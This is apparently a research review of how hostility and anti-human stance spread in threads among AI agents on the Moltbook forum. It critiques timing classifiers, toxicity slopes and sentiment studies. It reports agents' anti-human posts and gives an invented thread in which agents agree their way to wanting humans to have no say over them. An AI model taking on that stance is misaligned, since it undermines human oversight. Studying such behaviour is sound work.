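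The redesign may also have prolonged quarrels that used to end because the author never came back. The new encouragement to upvote affects which comments appear first.

A data set that runs from January to October combines threads from before and after the March change. If deep threads became more common after March, comments at depth 4 come mostly from the later period while comments at depth 1 come from both, so the pooled slope partly reflects differences between months rather than between reply depths. Researchers should calculate the within-thread slope separately for each period, exclude threads that were active both before and after the change, and report replies by post authors separately.

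### Telling human-influenced accounts by their timing

Li tried to identify human influence from the times at which agents post. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at arbitrary times makes the intervals less regular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. An agent with intervals of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1. One with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same mean but scores above 1.4. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided.

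Li posted the first version of *The Moltbook Illusion* on February 7. Five days later, Li posted a revised version with more data, and several results changed considerably.

| | February 7 | February 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts analyzed | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Autonomous agents | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced agents | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Mean comments, autonomous threads | 24.8 | 14.7 |
| Mean comments, human-influenced threads | 21.8 | 24.3 |
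| Is timing related to promotional and similar content? | Yes, weakly | No |

The revision requires five posts per agent instead of three and covers two weeks instead of ten days. Li notes that agents can look regular over a short period and irregular over a longer one. The classification therefore depends partly on how long the researcher watches.

Li's main evidence for the method is a natural experiment. According to Li, after security researchers found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone, the site went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's access key. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so Li reasoned that accounts with an attentive human behind them would return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent of all agents.

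This result is weaker than it looks, because the outage can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours and has 21 posts, with the outage somewhere in the middle, has 19 intervals of four hours and one of 48. The mean is 6.2 hours, the standard deviation is 9.6, and the coefficient is 1.5, so this regular agent counts as human-influenced. Li describes no correction for the gap. Agents that returned within hours had probably posted before the outage, so most of them have such a gap. The comparison group also includes agents that posted only before the outage or only after it, who therefore have no such gap.

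Another result in the revision fits this suspicion. When Li classified agents within short windows, 47.9 percent of those active from February 3 to 6 were autonomous, up from 9.2 percent before the outage. Li explains the rise by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the account of the key reset. (The length of the outage is uncertain as well, because the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.)

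Irregular timing also has causes other than a human. *Autoreflection* (2026), which analyzes three early Moltbook agents, lists several in a note on Li's method. Agents may respond to mentions, retry after hitting a rate limit, or stop because the owner closed a laptop. Like Li, the paper treats regular posting around the clock as good evidence of automation, but it treats irregular posting as only a weak sign of a human. The Passau data support this objection. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, yet their median intervals were below four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Although these figures include comments, which Li leaves out, the intervals are too short for a human to have typed the text.

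*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, which flags an agent only if it meets at least three of four conditions:

- less than 10 percent of its posts appear between midnight and 8 a.m. in US Eastern Time,
- it is silent for more than 12 hours in a row,
- its hourly number of posts varies more than that of 90 percent of agents, or
- more than 90 percent of its posts fall on weekends.

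This should catch fewer automated agents by mistake. It will still miss some people, since midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is afternoon and evening in Shanghai.

No version of the timing test has been checked against agents whose operators are known, and the revised classification leaves out the 82 percent of authors with fewer than five posts. Timing also can't show who chose the words. An owner could write "despise humans" into an agent's SOUL.md and never touch it again, and the agent's posts would count as autonomous.

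This limits what Li can conclude about the anti-human posts that made Moltbook famous. Li attributes them largely to people, because their first author had mixed timing (a coefficient of 0.88) and because such posts fell from 0.43 percent of all posts before the outage to 0.06 percent after it. But the search used terms such as "obsolete" and "superior to humans", none of which appears in the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans", which Jiang and colleagues found in thousands of posts. An increase in token messages would also lower the percentage, even if the number of anti-human posts stayed the same. People may well have been behind many of these posts, but the evidence so far doesn't establish how many.

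### How far human influence reaches down a thread

The first version of Li's paper also estimates how quickly human influence fades as agents reply to each other. It gives a half-life of 0.65 reply levels, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.78. If that is right, the share of the influence left after d levels is

remaining share = 0.5^(d / 0.65)

This is 34 percent after one level and about 12 percent (0.5^3.08) after two. The confidence interval gives a range of 7 to 17 percent after two levels.

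However, the estimate is based on message length, not hostility. In threads with a human-influenced opening post, average length fell from 108 words in that post to 19 at depth 2. In autonomous threads, it fell from 113 to 22, even though there was no human influence that could fade with depth. The simplest explanation for both declines is that replies are shorter than posts.

The revision replaces the single half-life with separate half-lives of 0.58 levels for human-influenced threads and 0.72 levels for autonomous ones, based on 267 threads that reached at least depth 2.

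| Depth | Words, human-influenced threads | Words, autonomous threads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 119 | 67 |
| 1 | 65 | 68 |
| 2 | 16 | 38 |

The two kinds of thread are closest at depth 1 and then move apart again, although Li interprets these figures as convergence. A half-life of 0.72 also doesn't describe the autonomous threads unless the fitted curve levels off above zero, because otherwise about 10 of the 67 words would remain at depth 2.

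The 12 percent figure can still illustrate how planted posts could change a depth profile. Suppose people plant a hostile opening post in a tenth of all threads, and agents otherwise write hostile messages 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that the excess over 5 percent in the planted threads shrinks at Li's rate, and that at each level all threads have the same number of comments.

| Depth | Planted threads | Other threads | All threads |
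| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 5% + 0.34 × 95% = 38% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 5% + 0.12 × 95% = 16% | 5% | 6.1% |

Hostility falls with depth in the last column because the human contribution fades out of the data, not because agents calm threads down. The agents' hostility rate never drops below its usual 5 percent, and the planted posts made them more hostile than they would otherwise have been. Starting the slope at depth 1 removes the planted posts but not their effect on the replies, so hostility still seems to fall, from 8.3 to 6.1 percent. If operators had their agents insult others deep in a thread, agents would seem to make threads more hostile.

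### Personas in a simulated forum

Researchers who build their own forum know every prompt their agents receive. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* describes 30 runs of a simulated copy of Voat's technology forum, each covering 30 simulated days. All agents used the same uncensored open model, Dolphin Mistral 24B. Each had a persona with an age, an education, a few interests and a right-of-center political leaning. The persona also set the agent's inclination to be toxic as "absolutely no" for 80 percent of agents, "no" for 15 percent and "moderately" for 5 percent. In all 30 runs, agents with a stronger inclination were more toxic on average.

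| Average toxicity score | Simulation | Real Voat | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | 3.8 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 | 0.85 |

Comments in the simulation are only slightly less toxic than those on the real forum, and three quarters of the difference between the two toxicity profiles comes from the opening posts. Comments are about six times as toxic as posts on the real forum but only 1.4 times as toxic in the simulation, so a comparison that began at depth 0 would suggest that people become hostile when they reply and agents hardly do.

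The researchers blame the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the choice of links. An agent that opens a thread must comment on an article, with little besides its persona to guide the tone. When it replies, it also sees up to three earlier messages, which give it something else to respond to. A persona with strong opinions should therefore affect the opening post more than the replies.

A smaller experiment with neutral personas is consistent with this explanation. Average toxicity fell by 46.7 percent overall but by only 26.2 percent in comments, so it must have fallen by more than 46.7 percent in opening posts. Removing only the political leaning had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance. These runs lasted ten days and had a far higher baseline toxicity, averaging 0.459, so the percentages may not apply to the main simulation. Still, they show that editing personas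 can considerably change how toxicity varies with reply depth, without any change to the model.

This simulation showed no escalation beyond the step from posts to comments. Escalation had little chance to develop because the average thread contained 2.5 messages and the agents had no memory beyond the few messages they were shown.

### Template comments

Some scripts paste the same text under many posts. Because the text of such a comment existed before its parent did, the comment isn't a reaction to the parent and can't be evidence of contagion. Templates are common on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found that 30.4 percent of post titles occur at least three times and token-trading messages in a fixed format make up 57.2 percent of all posts. In the Passau data, the account with the most unsafe items writes comments with an average similarity of 0.934, where 1 means identical.

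Li's data suggest how much the harmless advertisements mentioned earlier could distort a slope. In those data, 27.8 percent of comments at depth 1 were strongly promotional, compared with 7.2 percent at depth 2 and none from depth 4 on. If promotional comments are never hostile and 6 percent of all other comments are hostile at every depth, the hostile share is 0.722 × 6% = 4.3 percent at depth 1 and 0.928 × 6% = 5.6 percent at depth 2, a false rise of more than a percentage point. If the labeler counts scams as hostile, the same advertisements will make hostility seem to fall.

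To remove templates, a researcher can delete names, links and numbers, group nearly identical texts, and keep one copy from each account in each group. Keeping copies from different accounts is important because many agents independently write things like "Thanks, that helps", and deleting those friendly replies would make the forum look more hostile.

The filter also misses accounts that vary their wording. Li found four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, nearly all on February 5. Their comments were less alike than those of an ordinary account, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. The four accounts were detectable by their timing, with a median gap of 12 seconds when two of them commented on the same post.

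### Experiments that separate the causes

Cleaning the data reduces the influence of scripts, but separating the model's effect from that of its prompts requires experiments. The simplest is to run the same agents on the same threads with and without their personas. If hostility rises with depth only when the personas are present, the model's default behavior doesn't explain the rise. The personas should resemble those that owners use, which may require asking owners for their SOUL.md files.

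Swapping prompts between models tells more. Here are invented depth slopes, in points per level, for two models that each run with two personas:

| | Combative persona | Helpful persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Escalation here required both the combative persona and model A, and a study that tested only one model or only one persona would have missed this. The instruction files can be swapped in the same way. The Wayback Machine has saved the old checklists, so a laboratory could run identical agents with the February and March versions and measure the effect of the redesign separately from everything else that changed on the forum.

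To isolate the model's effect on hostility, researchers can cut real threads at, for example, depth 2 and have several models continue each one to depth 6 with the same persona and instructions. Because the models start from the same history, consistent differences between them cannot come from the topic or the agents that joined the thread. Each model should continue each thread many times, because its output varies by chance, and should have the option not to reply, as agents on Moltbook do. The threads should be recent, because newer models may have been trained on early Moltbook threads.

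These experiments don't measure how often people steer agents on the live forum. To estimate that, researchers could register their own agents, prompt half of them by hand, leave the rest to their schedules, and check how well the timing tests distinguish the two groups. Owners could also donate their agents' logs, which would show what the owners had typed, although those who had their agents post insults may be the least willing to share them.

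## How agents reply to hostile messages

Researchers can count how often a hostile message on Moltbook gets a hostile answer, regardless of the models, personas and instruction files behind the reply. Three teams have published figures that allow such a count, or nearly do: Feng and colleagues for conflict, Ben chaabane and colleagues for negative sentiment, and Zerhoudi and colleagues for toxicity. The figures suggest that conflict and negative sentiment tend to attract more of the same. They support this simpler finding better than the fairly reassuring interpretations each team offers, for example that agents walk away from quarrels or that replies neutralize negative messages.

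### What follows a hostile message

Feng and colleagues report that 13.7 percent of comments under Moltbook posts with conflict also contain conflict, compared with 3.6 percent under posts without it, a risk ratio of 3.8. Among replies to an early comment, 25.9 percent contain conflict if the early comment does and 11.1 percent if it doesn't, a risk ratio of 2.3.

The paper gives no counts, margins of error or shuffle tests for these rates, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap of almost 15 points. Even if the 25.9 percent came from only 200 replies, its margin of error would be about six points. Shared topics and combative personas are harder to rule out, because the comparison mixes threads about quarrelsome subjects with threads about everything else. The paper also leaves unclear which messages count as replies to the early comment. Its formal definition covers only direct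 replies, but its discussion of the result refers to "subsequent comments", which could include replies to other messages.

The sentiment study is larger and much better documented. Ben chaabane and colleagues labeled 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from January 27 to May 6, 2026, and paired each comment with the message it answered.

| Parent | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
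| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

The published test statistics imply that about 348,000 replies, or 23.5 percent, had a negative parent. The overall shares imply that 16.5 percent of replies to neutral or positive parents were negative, so the risk ratio for negative sentiment is 1.8. Similarly, 45 percent of replies to positive parents were positive, compared with about 24 percent of replies to other parents, a ratio of 1.9. On this evidence, a friendly message affects the tone of its replies at least as much as an unfriendly one does.

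Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 29.8 percent of toxic comments are under toxic posts, whereas 61 percent of safe comments are under safe posts. They conclude that toxicity often comes from the commenter and depends little on the post. But safe posts are much more common than toxic ones, so safe comments would often match their post by chance. If comments were placed under posts at random, the percentage of toxic comments under toxic posts would equal the percentage of all comments under toxic posts, and the same would hold for safe comments and safe posts. The paper doesn't give these percentages for all comments, so the table below uses each label's share of all posts and comments as a stand-in.

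| Label | Comments whose post has the same label | Share of all posts and comments | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 61.0% | 39.2% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 59.2% | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 29.8% | 3.1% | 9.6 |
| Manipulative | 38.9% | 17.3% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 19.9% | 7.2% | 2.8 |

Relative to this base rate, toxic comments match the label of their post more often than any other kind of comment, although the raw match rates suggest the opposite.

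However, the stand-in could be badly wrong. Let s be the true share of comments that are under toxic posts. The rate of toxic comments under toxic posts, divided by the rate under other posts, is then

risk ratio = (0.298 / s) / (0.702 / (1 − s))

If s is 3.1 percent, the ratio is 13. If 3.1 percent of posts are toxic but draw 3.6 times as many comments as the rest, as negative posts do compared with neutral ones, s is 10.3 percent and the ratio is 3.7. If 10.4 percent of posts are toxic, as in the data of Jiang and colleagues, and also draw 3.6 times as many comments, s is 29.5 percent and the ratio is 1.0, which means there is no link. The result can therefore range from a very strong link to none, depending on the missing value of s. Labeling by similarity adds to the doubt, because a comment about the same subject as its post will often get the same label whatever its tone. The Passau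 figures therefore provide little evidence for contagion and none against it.

### Neutral replies

Ben chaabane and colleagues describe their main finding as neutralization, meaning that negative messages attract attention and the replies then move away from negativity. They point out that 53.4 percent of replies to negative parents are neutral, while only 29.7 percent are negative. But more than half of all comments on Moltbook are neutral anyway. Measuring what a negative parent changes requires comparing its replies with those expected if replies were unrelated to their parents. The researchers' shuffle test provides that baseline.

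| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual replies to negative parents | 29.67% | 53.36% | 16.97% |
| The same after shuffling parents | 19.67% | 53.80% | 26.53% |

Neutral replies are no more common after negative parent messages than after randomly chosen ones. The share of negative replies is about ten points higher, and the share of positive replies falls by the same amount. If agents were calming each other down, neutral or positive replies should be more common after negative messages, not equally common or rarer.

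The researchers also report that negative parent messages get positive replies 1.5 times as often as positive parent messages get negative ones, which they treat as a sign of recovery. But positive replies outnumber negative ones across the whole forum, so the ratio would be about 1.4 even if the labels were shuffled.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about emotions. The researchers collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from Moltbook's first 23 days, sorted the English ones into six emotions or "neutral", and compared each post with the comments at depth 1. Between 68 and 76 percent of these comments were neutral, whatever the emotion of the post. Of the emotional replies to fearful posts, 22.9 percent were joyful. The researchers see this as a redirection of emotion caused by the friendly instructions in the agents' prompts.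 But joy makes up 26.3 percent of all emotional content in their data, so fearful posts get slightly fewer joyful replies than one would expect. Fearful posts also get more fearful replies than joyful posts do (47.8 percent of emotional replies, compared with 32.3 percent).

Anger is the emotion closest to hostility. It makes up 15.7 percent of the emotional replies to angry posts, or about 4 or 5 percent of all direct comments. Fear is much more common, at 40.7 percent of emotional replies. But Dube and colleagues explain that the classifier's fear category mostly picks up hedging and talk of uncertainty. In a sample of about 210 fearful posts, only 6.2 percent concerned a concrete technical risk. For comments, the classifier's agreement with human raters was low, with a kappa of 0.23. These results are therefore weak evidence about hostility either way.

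Dube and colleagues inspected the setup of one OpenClaw agent and found that its input contained about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) of instructions, tool descriptions and notes before any post was added. A 200-token post would make up less than 0.8 percent of the input. The rest includes persona lines such as "Push back when it matters" and Moltbook's advice to be welcoming. Dube and colleagues argue that these standing instructions largely override the mood of the post.

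The parent post is a small share of the text the inspected agent reads, which may explain why most replies sound alike. But the post may still have a strong influence, since a model usually pays close attention to a post it has to answer. The sentiment matrix also shows that replies vary with their parents. We don't know how typical the inspected agent is.

There is even less evidence that negativity fades quickly across the forum as a whole. Ben Chaabane and colleagues scored each post −1, 0 or +1 and looked at the 10% of days with the most negative posts. Average sentiment was −0.079 on those days and −0.071 three days later, compared with a long-run mean of +0.011. Sentiment had recovered less than a tenth of the way to the mean, and a day averaging −0.071 would still rank among the most negative 10%. The researchers call this partial support for a quick recovery, which seems to overstate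 the result.

### Replies further down the thread

The sentiment study by Ben Chaabane and colleagues comes closest to a measurement by reply depth. They split all comments into "first replies" and "later replies" and conclude that chains become more neutral as they deepen.

| | Number | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First replies | 1,290,524 | 19.56% | 52.75% | 27.69% |
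| Later replies | 189,441 | 19.92% | 60.92% | 19.17% |

Deeper in Moltbook threads, the share of neutral replies rises by eight percentage points. This rise comes entirely from a fall in positive replies, while the negative share barely changes.

The paper doesn't define "first" and "later" replies. The two groups add up to exactly the number of comments, so every comment belongs to one of them. "First" most likely means a comment on a post (depth 1) and "later" a reply to a comment (depth 2 or more). It is implausible that "first" means the earliest reply each message received, because the 1.5 million comments would then have to be spread across about 1.3 million messages, and a Moltbook post that gets comments usually gets several. On the likelier reading, 12.8 percent of comments are at depth 2 or deeper. Dube and colleagues found 5.3 percent, but their data end on February 18, before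 Moltbook added an instruction for agents to answer comments on their own posts.

If that reading is right, the negative share rises by 0.36 percentage points from depth 1 to the deeper levels. The margin of error is about 0.2 points if all comments are independent. With the clustering assumed in the earlier example, it is about 0.33 points, so the interval nearly includes zero. The rise is tiny in either case. The comparison is also between different threads, and probably different months, so sentiment within a thread could change more than this.

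The transition matrix can't replace the missing depth data, even if it is multiplied by itself to predict the tone of replies at depth 3 or 4. In the matrix, no category of parent gets neutral replies more than 56 percent of the time, so no mixture of parents could produce the 60.9 percent neutral share found among later replies. Agents evidently answer comments differently from posts, and the matrix mainly describes reactions to posts, which are the parent in about seven out of eight pairs.

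Conflict may change more with depth than sentiment does. Feng and colleagues report conflict in 3.6 percent of comments under peaceful posts and 11.1 percent of replies to peaceful comments. If these two rates are comparable, conflict triples from one level to the next even when the parent is peaceful. The researchers don't comment on this increase, and they describe conflict in comments as consistently low. Conflict could rise with depth and still be low overall because deep comments are rare. For example, if 95 percent of comments had a conflict rate of 4 percent and the rest had a rate of 12 percent, the overall rate would be 4.4 percent.

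This apparent jump may be misleading for two reasons. The 11.1 percent can only come from comments that received a reply, and these may be concentrated in livelier, more argumentative threads. The language model that labeled the comments may also have mistaken direct address for hostility. That probably doesn't explain the whole jump, since the false rise that Yue and Vance found with Claude Haiku among replies to news comments was 1.29 points per level, far less than 7.5. But they didn't test the OpenAI model that labeled the Moltbook data, and its error could be larger. Anyone with the MoltNet data could check by comparing conflict at depths 1 and 2 within the same threads and having people label a sample from each level.

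Most comments with conflict get no reply. As explained earlier, this isn't evidence that agents avoid quarrels, but the lack of replies still limits how long a quarrel can last. If comments with conflict receive replies at the 6.5 percent rate that Holtz found for all comments, and 25.9 percent of those replies contain conflict, then only about 1.7 percent of hostile comments lead to a hostile reply. This would also explain why Feng and colleagues call such replies rare while reporting that a quarter of replies to hostile comments are hostile. On these assumptions, most quarrels on Moltbook end because nobody replies rather than because someone replies without hostility.

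The public data set from Dube and colleagues contains about 150,000 comments at depth 2 or deeper, most of them labeled for emotion, but the paper compares emotions only between posts and comments at depth 1. Calculating the share of angry comments at each depth would take an afternoon. The sample is large enough for a margin of error of a few tenths of a percentage point at depth 2, but the labels are so unreliable that this precision would be of little use.

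### Accounts that are hostile to everyone

When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of replies to negative messages that were themselves negative fell from 29.67 to 23.46 percent. This drop alone does not show that busy accounts cause much of the contagion, because the paper omits the negative share of all replies after the removal. If that share fell from 19.6 to 15.5 percent, replies to negative messages would still be about 1.5 times as likely to be negative as replies overall, and the busy accounts would just be more negative in general.

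The removal also changes the data a great deal. In Dube and colleagues' sample, the top tenth of agents wrote 92 percent of all posts and comments. If activity is similarly concentrated in the sentiment data, the 23.46 percent figure covers only a small part of the forum. Neutral replies still outnumber negative ones there by 32 points, but as with the full data, this mostly reflects how common neutral replies are.

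In another check, the researchers removed "chronically negative" agents, and neutral replies again outnumbered negative ones, by 29 points. This check is less informative because removing agents for being negative is bound to lower the share of negative replies.

Some accounts seem to be hostile regardless of the thread they are in, as Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect. Six of the ten accounts with the most unsafe content have almost identical profiles. Between 63 and 66 percent of what each one writes is unsafe, and only 22 to 26 percent of its comments share the topic of the post, compared with an average of 53 percent across all authors. An account that ignores the subject of a post is probably not reacting to its tone either. The similarity also suggests that one person may run all six. Another of the ten stays on topic in 48 percent of its comments and repeats itself the least, so its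 unsafe comments could well be reactions to what it has read. An average over all toxic comments therefore hides the difference between indiscriminate hostility and hostility that looks more like part of an exchange.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers Chirper.ai from April 2023 to May 2024, when the site's models were much weaker than today's. The study found 9,813 agents that had written at least one toxic post. About 80 percent of them got slightly more engagement (likes, views and comments combined) on their other posts, while the remaining 20 percent got far more on their toxic ones. The researchers call this minority potential "super-spreaders". But a comment that objects to a toxic post raises its engagement as much as one that joins in, so we can't tell what kind of response these agents received.

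Toxic agents on Chirper.ai have a weak tendency to follow each other, even when only agents with at least four toxic posts count as toxic. Under that definition, the measure of clustering is 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 in two human networks on Twitter. This weakens the explanation that toxic agents mainly talk to each other, but nobody has published the equivalent figure for who replies to whom on Moltbook.

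### Agents placed in human threads

Live forums can't show how an agent would have replied to a different message. A simulation in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) comes closer to showing this. For each of 120 Reddit posts, agents continued the thread after 0, 5, 15 or 25 of the original human comments. In each of 15 rounds, an agent read the whole thread, chose a message to answer and added one comment. GPT-5.2 wrote all the agents' comments. Some agents had no persona, while others had an age, a gender and a writing style taken from groups of real Reddit users. The human comments all predate ChatGPT's release, so they are unlikely to include AI text.

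Detoxify gave the human comments an average toxicity score of 0.108. Agents without personas averaged 0.028 and those with personas 0.035. Reading 25 human comments instead of none raised the score of agents without personas by 0.012, a small but statistically significant increase equal to about 15 percent of the gap to the human average. The increase was equally large for agents with personas but fell just short of significance.

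In the experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues described earlier, a single hostile first reply had a far larger effect on the same classifier's scores. This is probably partly because they told their first agent to be hostile, whereas ordinary Reddit comments are mostly harmless, and partly because they used GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Neither result shows how current agents on Moltbook, with their many models and long prompts, would react to an insult.

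Chakraborty and colleagues could learn more from the Reddit simulation without any new runs. Agents also answered every post without seeing human comments, so each post has its own control for topic. The researchers could check whether the increase from 0 to 25 comments is larger in threads where those comments were more toxic. This would be slightly weaker than choosing the hostile comments at random, but it would separate the effect of the post from the effect of the human comments beneath it.

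The gap between agents and people also appears when average toxicity is plotted by order of arrival, and it persists regardless of how many human comments the agents had read. These curves don't measure reply depth. An agent could answer any message in the thread, so the fifteenth comment may well be at depth 1.

A small experiment on Chirper.ai suggests that prompts can also make agents more reluctant to repeat hostile content. Researchers asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents were 43 percent less willing when the prompt also asked them to consider possible harm. The experiment measured only stated intentions about the agents' own earlier posts, so a similar test of replies to someone else's insult would be useful.

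### Agents and people side by side

Agents were less hostile than people overall in two comparisons that each used the same labeler for both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues scored 12,701 comments in 485 Moltbook threads and found an average toxicity of 0.013, about an eighth of the figure for human Reddit threads. Feng and colleagues labeled Reddit and Moltbook messages with the same prompt. They found that conflict was about equally common in people's and agents' posts, but much more common in people's comments than in agents'.

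Neither team matched individual Moltbook threads to human ones, though Chakraborty and colleagues sorted both sets into the same four broad subjects. Detoxify may also exaggerate the gap, because it is sensitive to swearing, which is often not hostile on Reddit, and it would miss polite contempt from agents. Still, an eightfold difference is large, and the agents are probably less openly rude than people on Reddit.

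To find out whether agents are less likely than people to answer hostility with hostility, we have to compare pairs of messages and replies, because a lower level of hostility doesn't show this.

| Data | What counts | After a parent of this kind | After other parents | Ratio | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moltbook, comments on posts (Feng and colleagues) | Conflict | 13.7% | 3.6% | 3.8 | 10.1 |
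| Moltbook, replies to comments (Feng and colleagues) | Conflict | 25.9% | 11.1% | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Moltbook, all replies (Ben chaabane and colleagues) | Negative sentiment | 29.7% | 16.5% | 1.8 | 13.2 |
| Twitter, news outlets (Saveski and colleagues) | Toxicity | 30% | 18% | 1.7 | 12 |
| Reddit (Shankaran and Sharma) | Toxicity | 27.9% | 19.3% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| CNN (Cheng and colleagues) | Readers' flags | 9.6% | 5.9% | 1.6 | 3.7 |

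The table can't establish that hostility is more contagious among agents than among humans, even though all three agent ratios are higher than the human ones. One reason is that the ranking depends on the measure. Comments on Moltbook posts have the highest ratio, 3.8, but a smaller gap in percentage points than Twitter replies, because conflict under peaceful posts is so rare. The ratio can go higher when the base rate is low, up to about 28 at a base rate of 3.6 percent but only about 5 at 19.3 percent.

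The rows also measure different things. The pairs of negative messages include bug reports that answer other bug reports with no hostility. Conflict is closer to toxicity, but the labelers differ and make different errors. As discussed earlier, even the number of human raters per comment can change a ratio considerably.

Another problem is that Saveski and colleagues' Twitter data leave out direct replies to the opening tweet, whereas two of the three agent rows consist mainly of comments on posts. The row for replies to comments is the closest match, with a ratio of 2.3 compared with 1.7 for Twitter. On Moltbook, however, an insulted agent seldom returns to the thread, so most replies there probably come from bystanders, while on Twitter the target can easily answer. If targets retaliate more often than bystanders do, this makes agents look more restrained than they would be in a real exchange.

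Feng and colleagues are in the best position to improve the comparison because they already have conflict labels from one model for both Moltbook and Reddit. If their Reddit data include the links between comments and parents, they could calculate the same two ratios for people. They would also need a few thousand human-labeled pairs from each site to check the model's labels. Comparing only replies to comments, on similar topics, would then show whether agents answer hostility with hostility more often than people do.

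## Stance toward humans along a thread

Agents on Moltbook can answer an insult or object when another agent is insulted, but humans can do neither because they can't post on the site. The agents in a thread can therefore become hostile to humans while agreeing with each other in every reply, and a count of insults or quarrels between agents would stay at zero.

This happens in the invented thread below. The last column scores stance from +2 to −2, where −1 means a low opinion of humans and −2 means a wish for them to lose their freedom, their lives or their control over agents.

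| Depth | Message | Stance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "My human spent the evening repairing my memory files. Humans are good to us." | +1 |
| 1 | "How lovely! Mine means well too, though humans do forget half of what they promise." | 0 |
| 2 | "So true, and kindly put. They forget so much that I've stopped relying on their reviews." | −1 |
| 3 | "Thank you both, this is wise. Everyone would be better off if humans had no say in what we do." | −2 |

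Every reply is friendly and agrees with its parent. A toxicity classifier would probably score all four messages close to zero, so the toxicity slope would be flat, while stance toward humans falls by one point with each reply. With only three stance labels (favorable, neutral and unfavorable), the messages at depths 2 and 3 would both be labeled unfavorable, so the example uses five.

The usual tone on Moltbook makes such threads plausible. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that words expressing anger were over 75 percent rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit, in both posts and comments. Toxicity there could easily stay near zero at every reply depth, even if stance toward humans changes.

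### Replies that name no target

Suppose a fifth agent answers the last message in the example with "Exactly." The word expresses no stance on its own, but by using it here the agent endorses taking away humans' say. Replies like this are a known problem in research on human threads. *C-MTCSD* (2025), a collection of 24,264 labeled examples from Chinese social media, lists implicit targets as one of its two main difficulties. *Multimodal Multi-turn Conversation Stance Detection* (2024) found that an older language model, Llama 2 70B, detected stance significantly better when it could read the conversation so far.

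A simple way to score such replies is to code whether the reply agrees with its parent and then carry the parent's stance over:

stance of reply = agreement × stance of parent

Agreement is 1 if the reply agrees, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if it does neither. "Exactly" gets 1 × (−2) = −2, and "Well said" in reply to "Exactly" also gets −2. "Which files did she repair?" gets 0. Similarly, someone who agrees with a person denying a rumor is also denying it (*Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task Exploiting the Tree Structure*, 2016).

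A reply should inherit its parent's stance score only if it expresses no view of humans of its own. All three replies in the table agree with their parents, so carrying the post's stance down the thread would give every message a score of +1.

Treating "Exactly" as neutral can create a false trend. Suppose 20 percent of comments at every depth are unfavorable toward humans. At depth 1, 90 percent of those unfavorable comments mention humans, but at depth 3 only half do, because the topic is already clear. A labeler that reads each comment alone would mark 18 percent of comments as unfavorable at depth 1 and 10 percent at depth 3. The measured share would fall by four points per level even though the agents' stance stayed the same.

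### Where carrying the stance over fails

Irony reverses the meaning of agreement. The reply "Exactly, because we never lose a file" may defend humans, but a labeler that relies on the first word will record it as an attack on them.

Partial agreement is harder to handle because the reply is sincere. *How Agents Represent Humans* reprints a Moltbook post that says human validation slows agents down. One commenter agrees that validation takes time, but suggests that the real problem may be mistaken expectations rather than biology. Coding this reply as agreement would attribute the post's full hostility to the commenter.

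Disagreement causes a similar problem. If an agent answers the −2 message above with "No, that goes too far", the formula scores the reply +2, as if it strongly favored humans. The agent may only think that humans should keep some say despite their bad memory. Reversing the sign works for a rumor, which people either support or deny, but not for a scale with degrees. Raters should therefore read each disagreeing reply and choose its stance themselves.

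*How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang) reports that "people" in agent forums often refers to other agents, as in "the right people are posting real things". The study therefore excludes sentences in which "people" is the only possible reference to humans. This prevents many false matches but loses the sentences where "people" does mean humans.

*MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He et al., 2026) shows how reliably annotators can code a reply's relation to its parent. Ding, He and colleagues collected 3,482 parent-reply pairs from X and labeled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, elaborating, asking, neutral, unrelated or impossible to classify. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.74. The annotators tended to confuse agreement with elaboration, which matters little for measuring hostility. They also tended to confuse disagreement with sarcasm they couldn't classify, which is a more serious problem.

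The best of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right label for 80 percent of the pairs. It did much worse on the rarer labels, with an average score of 42 out of 100 when every label counts equally. Both messages in each pair contained an image, often a meme, so text on Moltbook should be easier. Newer models would probably also do better. But if each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a stance inferred through a chain of three replies is right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

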